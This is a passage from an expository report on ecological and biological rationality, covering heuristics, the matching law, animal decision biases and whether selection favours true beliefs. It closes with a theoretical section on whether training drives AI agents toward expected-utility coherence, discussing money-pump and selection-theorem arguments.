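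Knowing less can sometimes make a person's guesses more accurate. Someone who has heard of only one of two towns can use the recognition heuristic, which is to guess that the town she recognises is larger. Suppose she recognises 50 of 100 towns, and this rule is right 80% of the time. When she recognises both towns, her other knowledge makes her right 60% of the time, and when she recognises neither, she guesses and is right half the time. Over all possible pairs, she will be right about 68% of the time. Someone who recognises all 100 towns, and whose other knowledge is equally good, will be right only 60% of the time because she can never use the rule. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) explain in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that this effect occurs only if recognition is a better guide than further knowledge. They add that advertisers can weaken the link between recognition and quality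 by spending money on making a brand familiar instead of making the product good.

### Contests with other methods

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the heuristics with multiple regression on 20 data sets covering subjects such as city populations, house prices and school drop-out rates. They used each method to judge which of two objects scored higher. They tested it on the data used to train it, which measures fit, and on new data from the same set, which measures prediction.

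| Method | Cues used on average | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, compared with four for each of the two heuristics. The differences in predictive accuracy were small, though, and ordinary regression is easy to beat when data are scarce. Statisticians often use versions of regression that keep the weights from being fitted too closely to a small sample.

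Simple rules had less of an advantage over stronger methods. In simulations of the city-comparison task, take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than neural networks, decision trees or models that judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones. In 2017, Marcus Buckmann and Özgür Şimşek ran a larger comparison on 56 data sets, including machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. On average the heuristics were a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, but on many data sets they were the most accurate for at least some sample sizes. Their earlier study found that tallying did better than the other methods tested when there were very few examples to learn from.

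In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with assumptions, called a prior, and adjusts them to the data. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change her mind. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed how tallying and take-the-best are related to regression by proving that Bayesian inference turns into these heuristics when certain priors become infinitely strong.

For tallying, the prior is that every cue points in a known direction and has a weight close to zero. Each weight follows the positive half of a normal distribution, with mean η√(2/π), where η sets the spread. As η shrinks, the data have less effect on how much the weights differ. In the limit, the weights are tiny but equal, so comparing weighted sums gives the same answer as counting cues.

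The prior for take-the-best concerns the overlap between cues. For example, towns with airports usually have railway stations too, and regression corrects for this overlap when it sets the weights. An infinitely strong prior against using the overlap makes each cue's weight depend only on how well that cue predicts by itself. Deciding between two towns by the highest-weighted cue that distinguishes them is then the same as take-the-best.

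If the prior is very weak, the result is ordinary regression. Parpart and her colleagues found that priors of intermediate strength predicted best in all their simulations. They concluded that giving some information less weight is better than discarding it, and that heuristics succeed because their strong assumptions roughly fit the environment, not because they are simple. This undermines the claim that ignoring information is valuable in itself. But a person or an animal using an intermediate prior would have to look up every cue, combine them all and find the right strength for the prior. Heuristics avoid that work and are often almost as accurate.

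### No rule is best everywhere

No method of prediction is best in every environment, so a method's assumptions have to fit the environment it is used in. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved several versions of this in the 1990s, known as the "no free lunch" theorems. In a simple case, someone sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. If all eight sequences count equally, always predicting that the third digit will match the second is right half the time, and so is always predicting that it will differ.

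Some sequences of events are more likely than others. A bush that had berries yesterday probably has some today, so an animal that expects conditions to persist will do better than one that guesses. A rule's success therefore depends on how well it fits the environment, which is called its ecological rationality.

Natural selection can fit a rule to its environment, but Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may do well where they evolved and perform very differently somewhere new, such as a laboratory. Selection cannot favour one rule over another if they differ only in situations the animals never meet.

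### The matching law

Houston and colleagues illustrate this with the matching law. An animal obeys this law if each option's share of its choices equals that option's share of its rewards, so every option it uses gives the same reward per visit. Probability matching breaks this law, because someone who guesses the likelier side two-thirds of the time is right more often on those guesses than on the others.

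Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, report that researchers first observed matching in pigeons and later in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and humans, although animals often choose the better option somewhat less than matching predicts. Their mathematical analysis considers options that run out when an animal takes the food and refill later. Matching is the best policy in a wide range of environments if all the options refill in the same kind of way, but other policies can do better if the options refill in different ways.

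Suppose a bird chooses between two feeders on each visit. If feeder A is empty, it has a 20% chance of refilling before each visit to either feeder, and the food then stays there until the bird takes it. Feeder B has food on 36% of visits, however often the bird goes there.

| How often the bird visits A | Success at A | Success at B | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 36% | 36% |
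| Every second visit | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Every sixth visit | 74% | 36% | 42% |

A bird that goes to A on every second visit obeys the matching law, but gets no more food than if it never went there. It does best by going to A on every sixth visit. A then gives about twice as much food per visit as B, so a bird that shifted towards whichever feeder had given more per visit would go to A more often, until A's advantage disappeared. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* proves more generally that a learner ends up matching if it tries to maximise reward but ignores how its past choices affect what it finds now.

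The same behaviour may be sensible in nature. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a rule by which a bee switches to another species of flower after finding a certain number of empty flowers in a row. A lone bee using this rule may divide its visits in proportion to the rewards and so collect less nectar than it could, but bees normally compete with many others. Suppose one kind of flower produces 60 units of nectar and another 40. If 100 bees divide 60 to 40 between them, each gets one unit, and a bee that moved to the poorer flowers would get only 40/41 of a unit. When all the bees use the simple rule, they spread out in roughly this way, so none could do better by switching. Testing one bee alone removes the competition that makes the rule work.

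The loss from matching may also be small in many settings. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (Kubanek, 2024) reports simulations in which matching brought high or nearly optimal gains across a broad range of choices, after the decision-maker had evaluated the options only once.

### Rules for a changing world

Houston and colleagues add that researchers may be wrong about what is optimal because they study choices in settings that are too simple. Fawcett and colleagues develop this idea, pointing out that present conditions in nature help predict the near future, but laboratory tasks usually remove this connection.

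Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they learned about while hungry to one they learned about while well fed, even when the two are equally profitable. In one experiment, they did so even though the other source was more profitable. Past hunger doesn't change what the food is worth now, but this preference can help an animal in the wild, where hunger is a sign of poor conditions. Suppose the environment changes slowly between rich and poor, a different food is best in each, and the animal can't tell directly which condition it is in. It then does well to learn more strongly from food it finds when its reserves are low, because the right choice matters most in bad times. Evolutionary simulations produced this bias under these assumptions. The preference looks like a mistake in the laboratory because the experimenter decides how hungry the animal is, so its hunger gives it no information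 about the environment.

Fawcett and colleagues explain the "hot hand" belief similarly. Many basketball fans think that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, but an influential 1985 analysis found no such streaks. Most natural resources occur in clumps, so a forager who finds one berry should expect others nearby, and people may apply the same expectation to basketball. The belief may not always be an error. Boudry and colleagues cite evidence of real streaks in volleyball, and statisticians have since disputed the original basketball result.

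Fawcett and colleagues recommend testing explanations of this kind by starting with an observed bias, finding the simplest environment in which it would be advantageous, and then predicting where it should be strong or weak. One bias that needs such predictions is the contrast effect, in which an animal's response to a reward depends on whether earlier rewards were better or worse. Researchers have found it in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. These species may have evolved in environments that changed in different ways, or some may have inherited nervous systems that can't produce the effect, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

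### Starlings that choose news over food

*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports one of the largest losses shown in an experiment from following an apparently sensible rule. Six starlings chose between two options, and food either came or didn't ten seconds after each choice. One option gave food 20% of the time and immediately signalled whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time, but its signals carried no information. The birds could not use the signals to change the outcome.

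By the end of training, the starlings chose the informative option 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. Their preference was just as strong when the chance of food from that option was then reduced to 10%. At 5%, they still chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, though individual birds differed widely. They abandoned it only when it never gave food.

The birds understood the signals. When they could choose directly between signals, they preferred the one that meant food was certain to the uninformative ones at least 83% of the time, and chose the one that meant no food would come less than 6% of the time.

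Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing it to hunting. A predator that sees its prey escape gives up the chase and looks for something else, so early bad news saves time. Suppose a full chase lasts ten seconds and eating takes no time. A predator that can't tell how a chase will end, and catches half its prey, makes one catch every 20 seconds of chasing. A predator that can tell at once, and catches only a fifth, makes one every 10 seconds, because it drops the other chases immediately. In the laboratory, the starling had to wait the full ten seconds even after bad news, so the news saved it no time.

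If this is right, signals that come too late to save time should lose their appeal. In a second experiment, signals that arrived just before the outcome did not produce the strong preference for the poorer option. This supports the explanation, because the signals were as accurate as before and only their timing had changed.

However, the hunting model leaves out the time needed to find prey. If each search takes ten seconds, the informed predator catches one prey every 60 seconds and the uninformed one every 40, so preferring the informative prey would reduce food intake even in the wild. With these probabilities, the informative prey is better only if a search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. Drawing on theories of learning, Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that a bird choosing between two options ignores search time because it is common to both. Starlings may choose this way, but their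 rule would then maximise food only where prey is very easy to find.

### Did selection produce these rules?

A rule's success doesn't show that natural selection shaped it for its present use. To catch a high ball, a fielder can keep her eyes on it and adjust her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. She doesn't need to calculate where the ball will land, which baseball players predict poorly when they aren't allowed to run. This gaze heuristic is much older than ball games, and predators use it to catch prey.

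Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues (2022), in *More Thumbs Than Rules*, therefore distinguish a heuristic's usefulness from its origin. Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it evolved for a different use, or for none, and later acquired its present use. Feathers, for example, first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. The gaps between the skull bones of young mammals are a by-product of growth, but they also make birth easier. Mastrogiorgio and colleagues suggest that much of human reasoning likewise reuses brain processes that evolved to control perception and movement. They criticise researchers for speaking of an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics while saying little about how selection produced the tools.

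Gigerenzer agrees about the gaze heuristic and describes its use in ball games as similar to exaptation. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer argue that researchers can study what a rule is good for without knowing whether people inherit or learn it. They compare this to research on countershading, the dark back and pale belly that make many animals harder to see. The pattern evolved separately in many species, but biologists can still study what it does in all of them.

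This reply is enough to defend ecological rationality, which concerns where a rule works, but it doesn't show that people use take-the-best because their ancestors who used it had more children. The comparisons with regression did not test whether people inherit the rule or whether it affects how many children they have. Some heuristics, such as the short checklists that help doctors recognise heart attacks, clearly have a different origin. Mastrogiorgio and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the gaze heuristic is speculative, and the origin of most human heuristics remains open.

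### Choosing the right rule

A person with several heuristics has to choose between them, and in an unfamiliar environment she may have little idea which will work. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, sees this as a dilemma for ecological rationality. If each heuristic is good only in certain environments, and the environment keeps changing, she has to learn from experience which one suits her present situation, but no method of learning from experience is best in every environment.

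Schurz's solution is a dual account of rationality that keeps locally adapted rules, adds general methods of reasoning, and justifies both by their success instead of by intuition. In other work he has studied a general method called meta-induction, in which a reasoner tracks how well each available rule has predicted so far and gives the most successful ones the most influence. This can stop the reasoner from relying on a rule that keeps failing, but it can't produce a good prediction if every available rule is bad.

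Keeping such a record requires feedback, which is often missing. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that many important events are rare, that a single error can be fatal, and that results may come too late to connect with the choice. Doctors who decide which patients to treat first seldom find out whether they chose well, and mostly apply rules they learned at medical school. Even with feedback, learning can fail. In simulations of people learning the order of cues for take-the-best, a good cue that started low on the list stayed there because an earlier cue always decided the choice before the good one was tried.

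Inheritance and learning from others can fill some of these gaps. An animal may inherit a sensitivity to some feature of its surroundings that triggers one rule rather than another, and people can copy those around them. Both work only if the new environment resembles an old one in the relevant way, so neither removes the difficulty that Schurz describes.

### Does an evolutionary origin excuse a mistake?

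After a long run of red at roulette, many people expect black. This is the gambler's fallacy, since each spin is independent of the last. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that this kind of expectation would rarely be a mistake in a world without casinos, because most natural events do depend on what came before. After five days of rain, for example, a dry day may be more likely, because rain clouds eventually move on.

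Boudry and his co-authors reply that the gambler's fallacy is still a fallacy in a world with casinos. Pinker's argument explains why people have the habit, but an experienced gambler has enough evidence to see that it doesn't apply to a roulette wheel. They call the mistake in such defences a "locus shift", because the argument moves from how well selection shaped a rule to how well a person is reasoning. In this report's terms, the mistake is to treat biological rationality as psychological rationality.

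Boudry and colleagues think that a fielder who catches a ball without knowing how she does it deserves no more credit for her reasoning than a spider does for the geometry of its web. Her use of the gaze heuristic is neither rational nor irrational by the psychological standard. But some people who use the recognition heuristic can explain why it works, and will ignore it when they have evidence against it. Boudry and colleagues think these people are reasoning well, even if they don't know the statistics behind the rule.

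Other defences of human reasoning appeal to how problems are worded rather than to evolution. In the problem about Linda, the researchers took "probable" in its mathematical sense. To many people it can also mean "plausible", and the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were purely about logic. When researchers ask instead how many women out of a hundred fit each description, more people answer correctly, although the error sometimes persists.

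Doctors have faced a similar accusation because, in some experiments, they ignored how rare a disease was when judging what a positive test meant. Ignoring its rarity would be a serious error if the patient were picked at random from the population, but patients usually come to a doctor because they have symptoms, which makes the disease more likely. In an experiment by Gigerenzer and two colleagues, people took the overall frequency into account when they drew the cases blindly from an urn and could see that the selection was random.

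These people may have been answering a reasonable question that differed from the one the experimenter meant to ask. That explanation doesn't excuse a gambler who understands that past spins don't affect the next one but bets on black because it is "due". Many experienced gamblers are still tempted by the idea but don't act on it.

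## Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

An animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit is unlikely to leave many descendants. Many scientists and philosophers have concluded from cases like this that natural selection makes beliefs and perceptions mostly true. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer wrote in 1999 that vision "is useful precisely because it is so accurate". *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) quotes this view and rejects it. If these scientists and philosophers are right, selection should also favour reasoning that leads to true beliefs. Animals that are rational by the biological standard would then tend to be rational by the psychological standard, which judges how they form beliefs and choose actions.

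The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that selection rewards useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. Suppose an animal falls ill after eating a new kind of berry. If other food is plentiful, an animal that hastily concludes the berry is poisonous loses very little, even if the berry is harmless. An animal that waits for better evidence may die. The hasty animal therefore leaves more offspring, even though it has more false beliefs.

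In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), a reader mentions a similar example by Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and survives more often as a result. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and ran when the predator was 30 feet away would survive just as often. To show that selection favours a false belief, one must show that it leads to more useful behaviour than a true belief combined with a sensible rule for acting on it.

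### Cheap and expensive mistakes

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle helped to develop, applies to decisions in which one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose an animal that flees always escapes but loses 1 unit of fitness, while an animal that stays when a predator is there is caught and loses 100. If the chance of a predator is p, an animal that stays loses 100p on average, so fleeing is better whenever p is above 1%. An animal that hears a rustle and correctly estimates the chance at 2% should therefore flee every time. Although 98% of its flights will be false alarms, it will lose 1 unit per rustle instead of an average of 2.

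Haselton and Nettle concluded that selection favours biased minds. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that examples like this show only that actions are biased, not beliefs. The animal's estimate is exactly right, even though it makes many mistakes of one kind and none of the other. Its behaviour is what ordinary expected utility theory prescribes.

They also show how much behaviour should change when one mistake is more harmful than the other. If a mistake is z times as harmful as the alternative, an animal should act to avoid it whenever the probability of being in a situation where it could make that mistake is above 1/(1 + z). This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally harmful, 25% when z is 3 and 10% when z is 9. In the predator example, fleeing needlessly does 1 unit of harm and failing to flee does 99 units more than fleeing would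 have, so z is 99 and the threshold is 1%.

An observer who only sees the animal flee can't tell what it believes. It may know that the chance of a predator is 2%, think a predator is almost certainly there, or overestimate how bad it would be to be caught. Some biased responses involve no belief. People often cough when there is no threat to their lungs, because a needless cough does much less harm than a disease.

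Even careful experiments can leave it unclear what people believe. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett asked people to predict repeatedly whether the next place they searched would contain something such as fruit. The sequences were as random as coin tosses and every correct guess earned the same amount, but people guessed as if finds came in streaks. Their guesses suggest a false belief, since neither kind of mistake was worse than the other, but McKay and Efferson point out that no way of guessing does better than any other in such a sequence, so someone who knew it was random could have guessed the same way.

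A false belief can itself benefit an animal only if something prevents the animal from forming accurate beliefs or acting on them properly. McKay and Efferson suggest that accurate inference may require too much brain tissue, or that getting better at one kind of judgement may make the brain worse at another. If an animal is bound to misjudge when an approaching object will arrive, expecting it too early is usually safer than expecting it too late.

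A limit on action would have a similar effect. Suppose an animal can flee only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not to be nearby. If it accurately estimated the chance at 2%, it would stay and lose 2 units on average, so it would do better to overestimate the chance at 60% and flee. But the exaggeration can do harm if the animal uses the same estimate for other decisions. Suppose it could also hide in its burrow all day and lose 10 units by doing so, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a predator is above 10%. An animal that believed the chance was 60% would hide too, and lose far more by hiding than it saved by fleeing.

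### When selection favours Bayesian updating

Okasha, in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, asks how an animal should respond to new information. In his example, a foraging animal may be near a snake, a leopard or no predator, and its number of offspring depends on what it does:

| Action | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
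| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, the animal should stay, which gives it 5 offspring on average. Now suppose it gets a warning whenever a predator is near, but the warning doesn't reveal which kind. Snakes are twice as common as leopards, so after a warning the chance of a snake is 2/3. Climbing then gives 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 offspring on average, and fleeing gives 1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.33. An animal that climbs when warned and otherwise stays averages 6.33 offspring overall, compared with 5.67 for one that flees when warned, to make sure of at least one offspring.

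Okasha proves that this holds in general. A way of responding to signals maximises expected offspring exactly when, for each signal, it picks the action that maximises expected offspring given that signal. This is because the overall expected number of offspring is a sum with one term for each signal, so the animal can maximise each term separately. An animal will respond in this way if it starts with accurate probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and wants what increases its fitness.

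The theorem is about behaviour, though, and an animal could behave the same way without any beliefs, by following the rule "climb when warned". An animal with false beliefs could also behave this way if its errors cancelled out. If it thought predators were twice as common as they are but minded being caught half as much as it should, it would still flee at the right times.

The result also assumes a large population and separate risks. Okasha notes that when risks are shared, the animals that do best behave as if they overestimated the chance of conditions in which the whole population does badly. For example, the birds that did best by nesting in the valley 75% of the time behaved as if sun and rain were equally likely, although the chance of sun was 75%. Okasha doubts that animals can tell shared risks from separate ones, and concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating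 to evolve, but that the case is not conclusive.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go further than Stich and argue that selection generally works against accurate perception. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide the circuits underneath. Mark (2010) adds that such an interface saves time and energy because it needs less information. In the group's simulations, agents that perceived the quantity of a resource went extinct when they competed with agents whose perceptions reflected its value.

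Prakash and his co-authors tried to prove the point mathematically by comparing two strategies. "Truth" works out the most likely cause of each sensation and chooses the sensation whose most likely cause is best for fitness. "Fitness-only" averages the fitness of all the possible causes, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, a rich food is worth 20 units of fitness, and two more common foods are worth 4 and 3. If we call the two possible sensations red and green, the probabilities are:

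| Sensation | Food worth 20 | Food worth 4 | Food worth 3 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8% | 69% | 23% | 5.0 |
| Green | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6 |

The most likely cause of red is the food worth 4, and the most likely cause of green is the food worth 3, so Truth chooses red, while Fitness-only chooses green and gets a higher payoff.

According to the theorem, if fitness values and the probabilities of world states are picked at random, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of different sensations. This lower bound is 78% for 10 sensations and 98% for 100. The calculation assumes that the two strategies' top-ranked sensations are unrelated, which is doubtful because a sensation whose most likely cause is very nourishing will often also have a high average value.

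A more serious problem is that both strategies start from the same accurate probabilities. Truth loses because it ignores every possibility except the most likely one. An animal using Truth would never flee when it heard a rustle, because 98% of the time there is no predator. Fitness-only follows the rule in Okasha's theorem, so the example can equally be read as a case for accurate beliefs about probabilities.

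Hoffman's group would reject this reading. The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* makes the theorem conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring the state of the objective world, and the group rejects that assumption. In their own theory, the brain makes inferences about its own representations, which need not resemble the world at all. But an animal might not need the probabilities if it could store the average value of each sensation, so the theorem leaves open whether the animal needs to represent the world.

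### Many tasks and changing goals

Stored values are enough only while the animal's needs stay the same. Suppose the animal in the example becomes ill and the rich food no longer does it any good. The average value of red falls to 3.5 and that of green to 2.6, so the animal should now choose red. An animal that knows how likely each food is can work this out at once. One that has stored only the old averages will keep choosing green until new experience changes them.

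Prakash and colleagues reply that their theorem still applies when fitness values change, because at any moment these values are the same for both strategies. That is correct, but Fitness-only must recalculate its averages to keep up with the changes, which requires the probabilities of the foods.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues make a related objection about perception in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). They imagine a frog whose eggs die in water that is either too salty or too fresh. If the frog can have only two sensations, it should have one for water that suits its eggs and one for water that doesn't. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell fresh water from salty water, which those two sensations don't allow.

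They tested this with simulated agents that saw 11 levels of a resource in only two colours. Agents counted as seeing accurately if one colour covered all the lower levels and the other all the higher ones. Each agent knew its current task and could change how it acted on the colours, but not which levels it saw in which colour. After 1,500 generations, the most common way of seeing was accurate in the following shares of 1,000 simulations:

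| Number of possible tasks | Simulations that ended with accurate perception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Accurate perception can win with just two tasks, rather than thousands, if the tasks are different enough. It won every time when the two tasks rewarded very different levels of the resource, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half.

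The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues think human vision mostly works this way, and point out that people still see the lines in a visual illusion as unequal after measuring them. Other researchers dispute this. The standard for "accurate" perception is also modest, since the agents only had to preserve the order of the levels and could still see very different levels as the same colour.

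Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turns the argument into a theorem. If perception is fixed and the animal has enough different sensations, selection favours distinguishing two states of the world exactly when they differ in value for some task that the animal faces often enough to matter. The animal loses nothing by seeing two states as the same if they never differ in value. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. If the animal has too few sensations for all the useful distinctions, selection favours keeping those that matter most, so a hawk might see movement in fine detail but miss differences in the texture of still objects.

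Dalla Riva also describes an objection by the psychologist Barton Anderson. An animal that can sense only that its salt level is bad does not know whether it needs more salt or less. To correct the problem, it has to perceive the level itself, even if too much and too little are equally harmful.

### Overconfidence

People often overrate their own abilities, and the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2011. In their model, as National Geographic describes it, two individuals can each claim a resource. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight.

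A simplified version with invented numbers shows why overconfidence can spread. Suppose the prize is worth 3, a fight costs each animal 1, and rivals are equally likely to win. Most animals judge themselves stronger half the time, independently of each other, and claim the prize only then. They average 0.875 against each other. An animal that always thinks it is stronger gets the prize unopposed half the time and fights the other half, so it averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.75. Its type spreads until every meeting leads to a fight and the average falls to 0.5. A more modest animal would then average only 0.25, because it would claim the prize less often.

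If a fight cost 6 instead, the first overconfident animal would lose 0.75 per meeting, and an animal that underrated itself and never claimed would do better than either type. In this version, overconfidence can invade only if the prize is worth more than two-thirds of the cost of fighting. In Johnson and Fowler's full model, where animals differ in strength, overconfidence also spreads when the prize is large enough relative to the cost.

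But an animal can succeed without being wrong about its strength. With a prize of 3 and a cost of 1, an animal that knows it has an even chance of winning should claim every time too. The false belief helps only an animal that follows the rule "claim if you think you are stronger" and can't adjust it.

Real overconfidence may also evolve because it deters rivals. In *Evolving beliefs*, McKay and Dennett discuss the idea that a false belief in victory is adaptive if it makes an animal more confident and lets it signal that confidence honestly. If rivals back down from confidence that is hard to fake, an animal with an accurate view of its chances could not get the same result. McKay and Dennett also report that some of their critics think actually holding false beliefs may produce useful behaviour more effectively than following cautious rules for action.

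### Optimism in a game of trust

*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass, and the player who ends the game gets the larger share. In the six-step version, the second player gets 12.8 by ending the game at the last step and 6.4 by passing, so she should end it. The first player, expecting this, should end it one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so he should end the game at the first step. In experiments, people usually keep passing for a while.

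The simulated players differed in how many steps of reasoning they used, and they could make an error at each step. Unbiased players erred in either direction. Positively biased players erred only towards ending the game later, when the rewards are higher, and negatively biased players only towards ending it earlier. Players were more likely to copy the strategies of those who earned more.

At the error rate that best fitted one experiment, about 19% per step, positively biased players who reasoned only one step ahead took over completely when selection was strong. When selection was weaker, the model had a stable mixture of 60% such players and 40% who aimed for the largest reward without reasoning. Players who always ended the game at once never became common. The bias gave no noticeable advantage in a four-step game, but it helped over a wider range of error rates in an eight-step game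 than in a six-step one. When errors were too frequent, players did better by not reasoning at all.

Ending the game immediately is the best choice against someone who would do the same, but not against people who tend to pass. A player with accurate beliefs about such people would also pass, without any optimism. All players in the model started from the same fixed beliefs and none learned what others actually did, so the model doesn't show that optimism beats accurate beliefs. Saponara and colleagues also acknowledge that their "positive bias" might represent a willingness to take risks.

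People can also misperceive their situation and still choose consistently. Salahshour (2025), in *Perceptual Rationality*, models people who decide whether to contribute to a common fund. If four people share a fund that doubles every contribution, each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor. Someone who wrongly thinks she gets back more than she puts in will contribute, and her choice is rational given what she perceives. In the model, perceptions evolve, and the population ends up with a wide variety of them instead of one accurate view.

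### How far do the two standards come apart?

Drivers who wear seat belts usually know that a crash is unlikely, but also that a belt is a small inconvenience compared with going through the windscreen. Boudry and colleagues contrast them with people who think black cats bring bad luck. Our ancestors may have benefited from seeing too many causal connections, if missing a real one did more harm than imagining a false one. That could explain the superstition, but the believer still has no good evidence that black cats bring bad luck. The driver has good reasons for her caution, so it is rational in both the biological and psychological senses, whereas the superstition is at most biologically rational.

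Natural selection is most likely to favour false beliefs when a belief affects few decisions, or when other people respond to the belief itself, as they may to confidence. An animal relies on its perception of a branch's position when it climbs, feeds and escapes, so an error that helped with one of these would probably harm the others. It may use its opinion of its own strength mainly in contests, where overrating itself could help. This prediction fits the models, but many of the experiments so far have measured what people do without establishing what they believe.

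Some beliefs, such as those about what stars are made of, had no effect on our ancestors' survival or reproduction, so selection could not have directly favoured true ones over false ones. People learned what stars are made of by using general abilities, such as measuring and comparing, that did not evolve for this purpose.

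## Does training push artificial agents towards consistent choice, as selection is said to do?

Developers usually train an artificial agent rather than write its behaviour by hand. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They give it tasks, score the results and change the parameters to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the agent does. Over many rounds, behaviour that scores badly tends to disappear, much as natural selection removes a poor feeding rule from a population of birds. Some researchers have concluded that capable artificial agents will choose consistently, so that an observer can predict their choices by treating them as maximisers of expected utility.

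### The argument from exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky. An agent that violates the conditions of expected utility theory will supposedly accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Such losses make it less capable, and strong pressure from developers and market competition to make AI capable would remove the weakness. The resulting agents would meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and behave as if they maximised expected utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, more cautiously suggests that competition may favour agents that fit this description, even if nobody designed them to.

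Suppose a company's purchasing agent has £100 and a contract with cloud provider C. It prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A, and will pay a £1 fee for each swap to a provider it prefers. A broker who offers the three swaps in turn collects £3 and leaves the agent with C again. After 33 rounds, the agent has £1 left. Suppose training then rewards the agent for the money it has left. A change that makes it refuse to swap A for C raises its score to £98, because it pays £2 to reach A and then stops. That single change is enough to make its choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

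### Selection theorems

In 2021 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the term "selection theorem" for any result about which kinds of agent natural selection, training or markets will favour in a broad class of environments. Money pump arguments show that an inconsistent strategy does worse than some other strategy, and they become selection theorems if a researcher can also show that the selection process can find the better one. Another selection theorem is that gamblers who follow Kelly's betting rule end up with nearly all the money.

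Wentworth applies the idea to people too. If evolution removes agents that waste resources, people should have utility functions, but they don't. He thinks the reasoning is sound but that the existing theorems assume too much to apply to humans. The theorems typically require a resource like money, which the agent wants only as a means, and preferences that don't depend on the agent's internal state.

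A committee of two shows how an agent can avoid money pumps without a utility function. One member values X at £5 and Y at £3, and the other values X at £3 and Y at £5. Each vetoes any trade that makes him worse off, so the committee won't swap X for Y plus £1, or Y for X plus £1. To fit both refusals, a utility function would have to rank X at least as high as Y plus £1, and Y at least as high as X plus £1, which is impossible if extra money is always better. Yet no series of trades can leave the committee with the same good it started with and less money, because it never accepts a trade that harms either member.

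Newer selection theorems are about what a successful agent must know. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on what will follow from an action. An agent's regret is the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up. An agent with low regret must usually bet correctly when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but it can often be wrong when the chances are nearly even. If an event has an 80% chance, an agent that always bets against it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, so its regret is 75%. An agent whose regret on such bets is at most 3% can therefore bet the wrong way at most 4% of the time. But if the chance is 51%, even an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only about 4%.

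Nayebi also proves that some tasks require memory. If two situations look the same but call for opposite bets because of what happened earlier, an agent without memory can't tell them apart and must do badly in at least one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly concludes that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have a predictive model of its environment. According to Levine, a researcher can extract this model from the agent's choices, and the extracted model is more accurate if the agent can handle goals with more steps.

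These theorems assume that the agent already performs well, and they constrain its knowledge more than its preferences. They also apply only to what the tasks test. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. Houston and colleagues made a similar point about animals, whose rules can differ freely in situations they never meet. A purchasing agent could therefore predict cloud prices very well and still have cyclic preferences that no broker exposed during training.

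### Why the argument fails as stated

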